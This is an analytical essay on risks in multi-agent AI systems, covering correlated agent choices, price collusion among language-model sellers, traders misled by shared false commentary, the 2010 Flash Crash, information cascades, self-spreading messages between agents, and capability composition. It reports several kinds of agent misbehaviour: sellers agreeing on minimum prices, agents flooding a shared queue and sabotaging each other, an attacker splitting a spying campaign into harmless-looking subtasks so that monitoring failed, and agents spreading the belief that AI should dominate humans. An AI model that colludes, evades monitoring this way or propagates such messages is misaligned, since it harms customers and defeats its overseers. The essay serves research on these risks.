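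This stability can fail without warning. When Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 individual agents, long quiet periods alternated with sudden bursts of oscillation, which were not caused by having too few agents. Many different mixes of strategies keep the system steady, so the mix can drift at random among them while the load on each resource hardly changes. Eventually the system reaches an unstable mix, and the oscillations return until the agents' switching calms them again. Someone watching only the load would not see the drift.

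Klein and colleagues object that all such methods depend on the design of the agents, which nobody controls when anyone can connect an agent. They instead had the servers add the variety by rejecting requests at random, more often when busy. With the 100-unit delay, this cut the average job time from 167 units back to 161 and raised the average quality in the cinema version back to 9.6. This also increased traffic, since the servers turned away about a third of requests in the first version and two-thirds in the second.

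### Language-model agents that choose alike

In these older models, the researchers made the agents alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) offers evidence that agents running on current language models are often alike without anyone arranging it. When 30 agents came online together to build a game, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents free to write fiction on any subject repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another group, agents could talk to one another and were each told to create something impressive. More than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents that chose similar projects also ran into similar failures.

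This is correlated behaviour and does little harm by itself, though 18 agents working under one branch name will soon interfere with each other's work. The agents were unusually alike because they ran on the same company's models and often started from the same instructions. Anthropic expects more variety among agents with different histories, but still much less than among people.

When agents make the same choice, they can flood a shared queue with requests. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up background programs that requested a slot thirty times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job. A program can make many requests for the same job, so this ratio doesn't show how many jobs failed. A single program at that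 rate would make 2.4 million requests in about 22 hours.

If each request has the same chance of getting the next free slot, an agent that makes a small share of the requests can nearly double its chance by doubling its rate, provided the others don't do the same. If every agent doubles its rate, none of them gains and the system receives twice as many requests. This incentive might have been enough to cause the flood of requests that Anthropic attributes to agents acting alike, since agents running on different models would also lose slots to a faster rival. Similarity could still explain how quickly they all raised their rates. A comparison with a population of agents running on different models would help separate the two explanations.

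Code repositories are another resource that agents share. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game and counted how many of their proposed code changes were accepted into the shared program. In the groups of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980. Few were accepted, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running on the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on the same files and got most of their changes accepted. All of these agents shared a goal, unlike those in another Anthropic experiment, where agents with contradictory instructions sabotaged one another.

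Agents with the same model and instructions can divide up a task rather than crowd together. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and 15 software projects to search for security flaws. The agents specialised in different kinds of flaw and built their own tools. The group of Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21, and only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. The comparison is uneven because the group used about four times as much text and could search anywhere, while each separate agent had a fixed area. Within those areas, both methods found about the same number of flaws for the same amount of text.

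### Sellers who match prices

Similar agents may also benefit at someone else's expense. In another experiment by Anthropic, three to eight agents sold goods over repeated rounds. Each bought at the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. This is a version of Bertrand competition. In the textbook case, customers all buy from the cheapest seller, so if everyone else charges 15, a seller who charges 14.99 takes the whole market. In a single round, this incentive to undercut should push the price down to about 10.

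Repetition gives the sellers a reason to hold back. Suppose n sellers charge a high price and split a total profit of Π each round, so that each earns Π/n. A seller who undercuts the rest earns almost Π once, and then nothing if they respond by selling at cost for good. Let δ be the value of next round's profit relative to this round's. Keeping the price high is then worth Π/[n(1 − δ)], which beats undercutting if

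δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Sellers who care enough about the future can keep prices high out of self-interest. The threshold for how much they must care rises from 0.67 with three sellers to 0.875 with eight, so high prices are harder to sustain when there are more sellers.

Anthropic's agents began to collude almost immediately when they had a private channel. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

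Anthropic describes both outcomes as collusion, but the evidence for the second is weaker. Sellers with equal costs who competed fiercely would also charge equal prices, at around 10. We can only distinguish collusion from competition if we know how far the price is above cost and what happens after a seller cuts it. Anthropic reports neither for the sellers who only had the board.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ran that kind of test on much simpler programs in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. The programs acted as sellers that could not communicate and began with no knowledge of the market. They learned by trial and error which price earned most after each combination of recent prices. Pairs of sellers typically earned profits 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its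 price, the other cut too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. Many economists regard this pattern of punishment and return as the mark of collusion, even if the sellers never communicate.

In *Artificial Collusion*, however, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined how the algorithm works and found no immediate reason for alarm. It needs hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, far more than would be practical for most firms experimenting with real prices. Abada and Lambin (2023) studied a related market in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* and concluded that such results may come from programs that explore too little rather than from a sophisticated strategy. The objection about speed does not apply to language models, which reached an agreement within three rounds, presumably because they had already learned about price wars in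 training.

Competition law generally forbids sellers to agree on prices but usually lets them watch and match each other's. The agents with a private channel agreed on prices, which the law forbids human sellers to do. Agents that only read a public board would be much harder to prosecute, even if customers paid just as much.

It is unclear whether the sellers colluded because they were alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. The agents could talk and all settled on the same strategy, but they all betrayed at the same time and their rewards collapsed. Similar agents may adopt a joint strategy that helps or hurts them.

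### Traders with the same information

Similar traders could benefit a financial market, because if they all recognise a mispriced share they will quickly correct its price. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) examined when similarity helps in this way and when it causes problems. They divide each trader's order into a part proportional to the gap between a share's true value and its price, and a remainder. In a large population, the remainders cancel out if they are independent, but if they are correlated, part of their variance stays however many traders join, as with the correlated buyers considered earlier.

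Ross and colleagues estimated the correlation by giving seven language models 64 trading scenarios. The variance was 0.021 for a single model and would still be 0.010 with an unlimited number of models, so adding models could remove only about half of it. The correlation was higher between models that scored better on general ability tests. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

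The 21 pairs all come from the same seven models, so they are not 21 independent observations. The scenarios also varied recent price movements and analysts' opinions, and the remainder includes any sensible response to these as well as mistakes. Better models could therefore be more correlated partly because they respond sensibly more often.

The team then simulated a market in one share over 100 rounds. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Language-model traders saw the current price and a noisy estimate of the true value, and traded alongside "noise traders" who bought and sold at random. Each market used only one model. For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders ran on the model. In markets without noise traders, the average gap between the price and the true value was about 1.3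 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This order matched how strongly each model traded in response to a gap.

A strong response can also go too far. Suppose that traders on average order λ shares for each unit of the gap, and that the price moves by δ times the average order (this δ is unrelated to the one in the pricing game). Leaving the remainders aside, the gap in the next round is then

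G_next = (1 − δλ)G.

If δλ is below 1, the price moves smoothly towards the true value. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots but settles, and above 2 the swings grow, as they did between the two servers. The same traders could therefore steady a market where orders barely move the price and destabilise one where orders move it a lot. Ross and colleagues mention that the models made the worst moments more unstable, although they improved prices on average.

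The benefit disappeared when all the traders read the same false commentary. In every round, each language-model trader received eight comments saying that the estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high, with instructions to trade on a lower figure. When the true value jumped to 120 while the price was near 100, a trader who believed the comments would think the share was overpriced and sell. In markets with only language-model traders, the average gap rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Only 54% of Haiku's orders, 68% of Gemini's and 42% of Sonnet's moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% for all three models when the commentary was mixed and generic.

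Much of this failure was built into the design, because the researchers gave every trader the same comments and told them how to act on them. The traders were partly following instructions. The experiment shows that models which normally correct prices can be made to push them away from the true value together, and that adding traders who read the same source makes this worse. Mixing different models would not fix this, because the error comes from what they all read. The paper's title claims more than this. Sonnet 4.6, the highest-scoring of the three models, was the worst at judging direction, but three models are too few to establish that better models make a market riskier. Ross and colleagues also acknowledge that real markets have many related assets and traders who adapt, which could amplify or dampen the effects.

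### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs disrupted a real market long before language models. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 5% in five minutes, then recovered most of the loss in about ten more. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) released the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, that September.

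Their staff traced the crash to one large sale on a day when traders were already nervous. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. According to The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*, the company had made a similar-sized sale within the past year, but with some manual trading and a program that also took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that earlier sale took five hours to sell. On 6 May the program sold about 35,000 in less than 14 minutes.

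The program sold so fast because of a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, absorbed the first contracts and then began selling too. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the staff's description of a "hot potato" effect, in which these firms rapidly passed the same contracts back and forth. Each pass counted as trading volume, and the selling program sent more orders as volume rose (CNNMoney, 2010). If traders pass 1,000 contracts around five times, the volume is 5,000, and a program set to sell 9% of volume will aim to sell about 450 more, even though no new buyers have appeared. The staff concluded, in a passage reprinted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), that high volume is "not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity", meaning the ease of trading without moving the price.

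Participants could not easily see the danger. In the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010), an SEC official who worked on the investigation, explains that the number of offers close to the current price, which traders could see, stayed stable for most of the day. But the total number of contracts that buyers were bidding for, across all prices, fell from about 100,000 in the morning to under 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 some five minutes later. At that point the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

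Researchers disagree about how much of the crash the large sale explains. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues broadly support the official account and summarise the rival ones. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the selling program never submitted orders that would trade at once, and so could not have pushed the price down directly. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its orders were of that kind, but suggest that the usual link between the prices of futures and shares may also have broken down. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs of abnormal trading hours before the crash. In 2015, US authorities also charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

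The role of high-frequency traders is also disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues compared these traders' second-by-second trading during the crash with that of the previous three days and found that their response to prices did not change. High-frequency traders and slower intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. An early version of the paper concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but did make prices more volatile. Berman likewise rejected the idea that they directly caused the crash, and also the idea that they steadied the market. If they behaved as they did on ordinary days, testing their programs on an ordinary day would have revealed nothing wrong.

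Ross and colleagues cite the Flash Crash as a case of algorithms with similar rules acting in step, but the official account suggests that the futures market became unstable because programs followed different rules. One sold according to trading volume, while others created volume by trading with each other.

Similar choices mattered more in the next stage, when the trouble reached individual shares and many firms that normally stood ready to buy withdrew at about the same time. In interviews, the firms told Berman's colleagues that prices were moving too fast and that they were reaching their risk limits. Many also could not tell whether the prices were real or a fault in their data. Withdrawing was prudent for each firm, but so many did it at once that almost no buyers were left. Over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 shares and funds, were made at prices at least 60% away from those of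 a few minutes earlier. Shares in Procter & Gamble, a large maker of household goods, were down 23% one minute and as much as 36% the next, then rose by more than a quarter within five minutes.

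## How do errors and ideas spread from agent to agent?

The traders who read the same false commentary all got their error from one outside source. An error can also start with a single agent and reach others through what that agent does, says or writes down, even when every agent reasons correctly.

### How sensible followers go wrong together

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) described how cascades can form when people make decisions one after another. In a cascade, someone who has seen the earlier choices does best to copy them, whatever their own evidence suggests.

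Suppose agents decide one after another which of two suppliers, A or B, is reliable. At the start, each supplier is equally likely to be the reliable one. Each agent gets a private clue that is right two times in three, and sees the earlier agents' choices but not their clues. If the evidence is tied, an agent follows its own clue.

The first agent follows its clue. The second does too, because a clue that conflicts with the first choice only ties the evidence. Later agents can therefore infer both clues from the first two choices. Each clue favours one supplier by odds of 2 to 1, so if both agents chose A, the odds for A are 4 to 1. A third agent with a clue for B can only lower the odds to 2 to 1, so it still does best to choose A. The fourth agent knows that the third would have chosen A whatever its clue, so it learns nothing from that choice and also starts from odds of 4 to 1. Every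 later agent chooses A for the same reason, so even a thousand identical choices would be based on only the first two clues.

The first two clues are both right with probability 4/9, both wrong with probability 1/9, and in conflict with probability 4/9. If they conflict, they cancel out and the next two agents start afresh. The chance that the cascade settles on the wrong supplier is therefore

(1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5.

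There is a 98% chance that a cascade has begun by the time ten agents have chosen.

A cascade is right 80% of the time, however many agents join it. That is better than the 67% an agent could manage alone, but a large group could do far better by pooling its clues and following the majority. Seven agents would then be right 83% of the time, and 101 would be wrong less than one time in 3,000. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), describes cascades as a complete blockage of learning.

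Cascades are also fragile because they are based on little evidence. Suppose a later agent is known to have a clue that is right nine times in ten. If the clue favours B, its odds of 9 to 1 outweigh the 4 to 1 for A, so the agent can switch to B, and the agents after it will follow.

All this assumes that agents see each other's choices but not the reasons for them. Language-model agents can pass on their reasons too, which should make it easier for later agents to catch a mistake.

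### Who speaks first

In practice, later agents often fail to do so. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents assess 5,760 invented loan applications. The agents ran on the same model but had different roles: consumer advocate, data scientist, regulator and risk manager. Interaction topology means who sees whose output, in what order, and how the group reaches a decision. In one arrangement, the agents spoke in turn, each reading the application and everything earlier agents had written, and the last one decided. In the other, they worked separately and a judge, also a language model, weighed their recommendations.

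| Model (size in billions of parameters) | Speaking orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Approval rate with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72) | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | not reported |

With the small Llama model, changing only the speaking order moved the approval rate by 59 percentage points. The agents approved fewer applicants when the risk manager or the regulator spoke early, and more when the consumer advocate or the data scientist spoke first.

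Agents running on the large models agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an earlier error, while those on the small model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. Later agents must often have followed earlier ones, because changing the order moved the large Llama model's approval rate by 22 points. The order would have made no difference if four competent agents had read the same application and independently reached the same verdict. This differs somewhat from the cascade of 1992 because no agent had a private clue. Each had the whole application and could have disagreed.

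Using a judge removes the effect of order because no agent speaks first. But with the small model, the judge approved 95% of applicants with low credit scores and all the others, a result useless to a lender. With the large Llama model, it approved 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores.

The paper's results don't support the claim in its full title that safety and fairness depend on topology, "Not on Model Scale or Alignment". Moving from the small Llama model to the large one cut the effect of speaking order from 59 points to 22, and the judge failed with one model but not with the other. The researchers also kept the agents' instructions fixed and never compared better-aligned agents with worse ones. They showed that topology can matter a great deal when the agents stay the same, but they didn't show that it matters more than the agents themselves.

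In Anthropic's game-building experiment, by contrast, instructions about how to organise made little difference to the results, while the choice of model made a large one. The company tried three sets of instructions: one left the agents to form their own teams, one prescribed what kinds of team to form, and one put a single agent in charge as chief executive. The experiment is only a weak test of topology, because the agents had the same forum and code repository in all three versions.

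### Trusting too much and too little

All the agents in the loan experiment had the same information. In August 2026 Anthropic also reported two experiments in which agents had to rely on what others told them.

One experiment tested whether an agent notices a liar. A listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe, so it relied on four scripted scouts that each reported part of the truth. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered, and nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the lying increased, the accuracy of the route decisions fell to about 62% for Anthropic's Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Claude Mythos 5.

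The other experiment tested whether groups of four agents could combine facts split among them to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, and each agent also knew something the others did not. Suppose all four know the same three points in favour of Ann, and each knows a different point in favour of Ben. Each agent knows three points for Ann and only one for Ben, so it prefers Ann. But together they know four points for Ben, so he is the better choice if all points count equally.

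Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model. Most of the agents in a group voted for the right option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. The weaker groups did worse than one coin toss for the whole group, which would have been right half the time, because the facts they had in common were misleading. Human groups have the same trouble. Members either never mention what only they know or don't press the point once a consensus has formed.

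More scepticism would help the listener but harm the group. If agents disregarded any claim that came from only one source, the listener would ignore the liar's inventions. But the group would also ignore all four points in favour of Ben, since each comes from one agent, and would choose Ann. Anthropic concludes that simply raising or lowering trust would fix one problem and worsen the other.

An agent could handle both cases by distrusting only sources that others have contradicted. It would catch the liar, whose reports contradict those of other scouts, and still choose Ben, because nobody contradicts the points in his favour. Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, which suggests that one model can do both. Its lead is also further evidence against the view that topology matters more than the model, because the groups had the same arrangement and their success still ranged from 17% to 85%.

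### When an idea keeps spreading

An idea can travel well beyond the agents that first hear it if those who accept it pass it on. Call an agent that does so a carrier, and let R be the average number of new carriers that each carrier creates. If a carrier meets c agents that have not yet heard the idea, and wins over each with probability p, then

R = cp.

The epidemic threshold is R = 1. Below it, each generation of carriers is on average smaller than the last, and an idea that starts with one agent reaches an average of 1/(1 − R) agents, including the first. With ten contacts and p = 0.05, R is 0.5 and the idea reaches two agents on average. Above the threshold, the number of carriers can grow exponentially until few agents are left to reach, although the idea may still die out early by chance. With 30 contacts and the same p, R is 1.5, and the tenth generation has about 58 new carriers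 on average.

The agents in these two cases are equally hard to persuade and differ only in their number of contacts. A developer can estimate p by testing agents in pairs, but c depends on how other people later connect them. Greater composability can therefore push a population over the threshold even if the agents don't change. A shared file or message board can do the same, because everyone who reads an entry is a contact of the agent that wrote it. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) describes an example from the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which later agents on an unsanctioned message board accepted an early agent's mistaken reading of how their task was graded.

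The average number of contacts can be a poor guide if a few agents have far more than the rest. In a network that is otherwise random,

R = p(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩,

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of contacts and ⟨k²⟩ the average of its square. If every agent has four contacts, an idea can spread only if p is above one third. Now suppose that 99% of agents have two contacts and 1% have 200. The average is still about four, but p needs to be only about 1%, because an idea soon reaches a well-connected agent and from there many others.

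### Messages that ask to be passed on

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured how well ideas spread when they include a request to pass them on. The researchers used an automated search to find wordings that spread, so the rates they measured are probably higher than those for ideas that arise by chance.

In one setting, agents exchanged messages in pairs, and the researchers wiped the context of any agent carrying an idea before it met another agent. The idea survived only if the carrier had saved it in a file. If the carrier loaded that file automatically at the start of every session, it passed the idea to the next agent 55% of the time. For any other file, the rate was 17%, mostly because the carrier never brought the idea up. The idea would therefore need about two contacts per carrier to keep spreading in the first case and about six in the second.

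Ideas often changed as agents retold them in their own words. One message about the dominance of American technology became a note about the agents' dependence on their Linux computers. Such messages could spread just as well after losing their original point.

The other setting was a team of six coding agents, one of which started with a belief to promote and could only send messages. Harmless beliefs, such as a concern for whales, spread more widely than harmful ones. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Far fewer agents took up the promoted belief when the first agent could reach only one teammate, which could in turn reach the others.

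The researchers easily stopped the spread by adding a short paragraph to the agents' instructions that warned them about self-spreading ideas. This made the agents almost completely immune, and some persuaded the carrier to delete the message. The researchers then tried more than 150 wordings to get past the warning, using agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond one agent. With p so close to zero, even a very large number of contacts would not be enough to keep an idea spreading.

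The warning probably works because these messages are easy to recognise, since they have to ask openly to be passed on. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited, and accept that a subtler message might get past agents who have been warned. Their meetings were also short, and most agents had little else to do, while those with a task of their own often forgot to pass the idea on. A warning about other agents' messages may also do little about aims an agent already has. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), agents given misaligned aims carried them into later sessions, and this happened with every model tested.

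### Influence that no message mentions

Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, expects influence through hidden associations to be much harder to filter. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested such influence on the small model Qwen2.5 7B in *Thought Virus*. They tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers and found, for instance, that telling the model to favour 613 makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

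They then arranged six agents in a line, told the first to favour one of these numbers, and had it pass on that preference. Afterwards they asked each agent for its favourite animal. They discarded the conversations in which the animal came up, which were under 1% of the total.

Talking about any number could change the answers, so the baseline is conversations about random numbers. On average, the numbers linked to lions made the first agent name the lion 20 times as often as random numbers did. The third agent named it five times as often, and the sixth about twice as often. By the sixth agent, the effect was still statistically significant for only three of the ten animals. Sending replies back up the line made no significant difference.

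The effect on truthfulness was small. In a line of three agents, the researchers compared the numbers that most improved the first agent's score on a test of common misconceptions with those that most reduced it. Scores with the best and worst numbers differed by 1.8 percentage points for the first agent and 1.3 for the third. Averaged over ten numbers of each kind, the gap was 1.0 points for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. The conversation itself lowered accuracy more, from 78.7% to between about 71% and 74%, whichever kind of number the agents discussed. The *Thought Virus* paper originally had "Viral Misalignment" in its subtitle, but the version listed by the machine-learning conference ICML has "Spreading Subliminal Biases" instead, which fits the results better.

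The bias fades at each step, so it would not travel far along a line like this one. An agent that directly messages hundreds of others could still influence many of them at the first step, where the effect is strongest. The links between numbers and animals also differ from model to model, so a population that mixes models should be harder to influence this way.

### What Moltbook can show

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and let researchers look for errors and ideas spreading outside the laboratory. Within days, its agents appeared to have founded a religion and written manifestos against humanity. De Marzo and Garcia argue in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) that contacts on Moltbook are so uneven that there is no epidemic threshold, and that misinformation could reach every agent through the best-connected ones. However, the threshold disappears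 completely only in an infinitely large network, and an idea still needs agents that will pass it on.

The messages seem to have stayed well below the threshold at which they would keep spreading on their own. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched about 700,000 posts, after removing a large spam campaign, and found some 2,000 attempts by about 400 accounts to start a self-spreading message. In almost every case, one account or a handful wrote most of the related posts. In the clearest example, seven accounts posted nearly in sync. A few other agents did as the posts asked, but nearly all of them stopped when the seven did. The agents' religion lasted slightly longer without its main promoter, though its fame among people may explain that.

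People were also behind much of what happened on the site. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, and that a security flaw let people post as any agent. Li used the timing of posts to separate agents acting by themselves from those that people were prompting. Most agents ran on software that wakes them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person stepped in. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to count as autonomous, 54.8% posted irregularly enough to count as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. None of the six phenomena that attracted wide attention began with a clearly autonomous agent.

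Timing is an imperfect sign of human involvement, because a technical fault can also make an agent post irregularly. Li also found no link between timing and other signs of human involvement, such as promotional language. The main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 88% had irregular timing. But owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, so this may only show which owners were paying attention.

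An agent that posts on its own regular schedule can still express its owner's ideas. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people write files that specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Users interviewed for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) shaped their agents' material, direction and limits more than they shaped individual posts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) also reports that its study did not verify that all the accounts were agents or compare them with people on an ordinary forum, so behaviour that looks peculiar to agents may be common to online discussion.

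Human involvement therefore undermines the claim that Moltbook's agents created a culture by themselves. It casts much less doubt on the finding that messages failed to spread, because people who repeatedly post a message make it seem to spread more easily than it does. Li also found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, so there were few long exchanges in which an idea could pass from agent to agent. But Papadopoulos and colleagues searched for open requests to spread a message, so they would have missed any influence as indirect as a favourite number.

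## Why can safe components make an unsafe system?

Errors and ideas spread when agents influence one another. A group of agents can also become dangerous even if no agent misleads or persuades another, because its members can do things together that none can do alone.

Suppose a company runs two agents. One can read private salary records but cannot publish, and the other can post to the company's public web page but cannot read the records. An auditor checks each agent separately and correctly finds that neither can publish anyone's salary on its own. Then someone gives both agents access to a shared folder. The first saves a summary of the records there for a manager, and the second posts whatever is new in the folder. The salaries become public, although both agents have only done their usual jobs.

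The general argument has three premises:

1. Auditors check each part separately.
2. Some harmful outcomes need capabilities that different parts hold.
3. A check of one part covers only what that part can bring about by itself.

If all three premises are true, every part can pass its check while the whole system can still do harm. An auditor could make the third premise false by rejecting any agent that might do harm when paired with the worst possible partner, but that would rule out both of the company's agents and most other useful ones.

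Some people exploit this gap on purpose. Anderson describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 used Anthropic's model Claude to split a spying campaign into subtasks that looked harmless, then gave them to separate Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the campaign while the work was divided this way.

### Working out what a group can reach

The capability closure of a set of capabilities is everything that someone who starts with them can reach by applying known rules over and over. Each rule has the form S → v, which means that anyone with all the capabilities in S can also get v. If C₀ is the starting set, each step gives

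C_(i+1) = C_i ∪ {v : S → v is a rule and S ⊆ C_i},

and the process stops when a step adds nothing new.

To see the steps, suppose that the salary records are in an encrypted backup. One agent can read the backup, a second has the key, and a third can post to the public page. There are two rules:

- backup + key → salary records
- salary records + public page → published salaries

The three agents together start with the backup, the key and the public page. The first step adds the salary records, the second adds the published salaries, and the third adds nothing. No two of the agents could have published the salaries. The first two can decrypt the records but have nowhere to publish them, and neither of the other pairs can decrypt them. An auditor who checked every agent and every pair would miss the leak. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, but 1,048,575 groups of one or more.

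An auditor who knows all the rules can check the closure for all 20 agents instead of checking a million groups. If that closure contains nothing harmful, every smaller group is safe too, because in this model adding an agent never removes a capability. The number of groups matters to someone who has to test them by running them, or who finds that the full group is unsafe and wants to know which smaller groups are safe.

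The model also cannot represent an agent that makes the others safer, such as a guard that inspects every post before it goes out. Adding a guard could make an unsafe group safe.

### A theorem about joint capabilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) applied this model to AI agents. Some capabilities are forbidden, and a set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains none of them. The main theorem is that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe. The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden and the only rule is u₁ + u₂ → f. The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe, but their union is unsafe because u₁ and u₂ together produce f, as with the two salary agents.

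Combining two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe only if some rules need several capabilities at once. If every rule needed only one, one of the two sets could already reach anything the combined set could.

Spera works for the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent application covers the paper's methods. Spera accepts that the failure is "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians have long studied rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and security engineers have spent decades studying attackers who combine privileges. A follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), proves that the model is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a language for querying databases. Engineers can therefore use existing database methods to update the answer after a small change without recomputing it from scratch.

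Computing a closure is quick. The algorithm counts how many capabilities each rule still lacks and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. With n capabilities and m rules that each need at most k capabilities, this takes on the order of n + mk steps. For 1,000 capabilities and 10,000 rules that need three each, that is about 31,000 steps, which take a computer a fraction of a second.

The paper's other mathematical results are less reliable:

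- Spera states that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a given set is minimally unsafe, meaning unsafe but safe without any one of its members. No fast method is known for problems of that kind. But the paper's own algorithm can settle the question by computing the closure of the whole set, then computing it again with each member left out. For a set of ten capabilities, that takes 11 quick runs. Listing all the minimally unsafe sets is what can be slow. If a leak needs one tool from each of 30 pairs, there are over a billion ways to choose the tools.
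- Spera also states that new capabilities bring diminishing returns, and bases a guarantee for a shortcut method on this. The three-capability example contradicts it. Adding u₂ to an empty set brings one capability, but adding it to a set that contains u₁ brings two, u₂ and f.
- A third result is that detecting joint capabilities is P-complete, which means that a computer can do it fairly quickly but probably can't speed it up much by splitting the work among many processors. The proof covers whether a group can reach one named capability, and not, as Spera states, whether it gains any joint capability at all.

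None of these problems affects the main theorem, which the three-capability example proves by itself.

The theorem matters in practice only if joint rules are common. Spera examined 900 records of multi-step tool use from two public benchmarks and found at least one joint dependency in 42.6% of them (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). These are ordinary dependencies between tasks. In Spera's example, finding the best price for a trip needs the customer's profile, a flight search and a hotel search. The figure suggests that joint rules are common, but it does not measure how many of them lead to harm. The ToolBench result also depends on an automatic labelling rule, which two people checked on a tenth of the records. Spera has yet to repeat the study on two further benchmarks.

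### Secrets that leak through a loop

Computer security researchers found a subtler failure decades earlier. They studied systems with secret and public users, and wanted public users to learn nothing about secret activity, so whatever a public user saw had to be compatible with any secret activity. McLean (1994) explains in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* why this property is unusual. An auditor can tell from a record of one run whether a program published a salary, but to tell whether an output reveals anything about secret activity, the auditor has to know what else the system might have done.

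McLean analyses an example by McCullough, another security researcher. In a slightly simplified version, two programs process secret requests. A public user can ask each program whether anything is pending. A program that has answered all its requests may reply "nothing to cancel" or stay silent. This reply is harmless from either program alone, because the program may have received no requests or finished them all.

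When the two programs are connected in a loop, each sends its finished requests to the other. Once a secret request enters the loop, one of them always has it. If both reply "nothing to cancel", the public user learns that nobody has made a secret request. The connected pair therefore reveals information that neither program revealed when it ran alone.

McCullough's example did not show which connection caused the leak. McLean proved that this form of secrecy survives when one system only passes its output to another, but may fail when the second also sends something back. Agents that hold a conversation are connected in both directions. In McCullough's example, the public user works out the secret from two harmless replies, and neither program gains access to a secret file. The capability model would therefore not detect the leak unless someone had already written a rule for it.

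### Properties that survive combination

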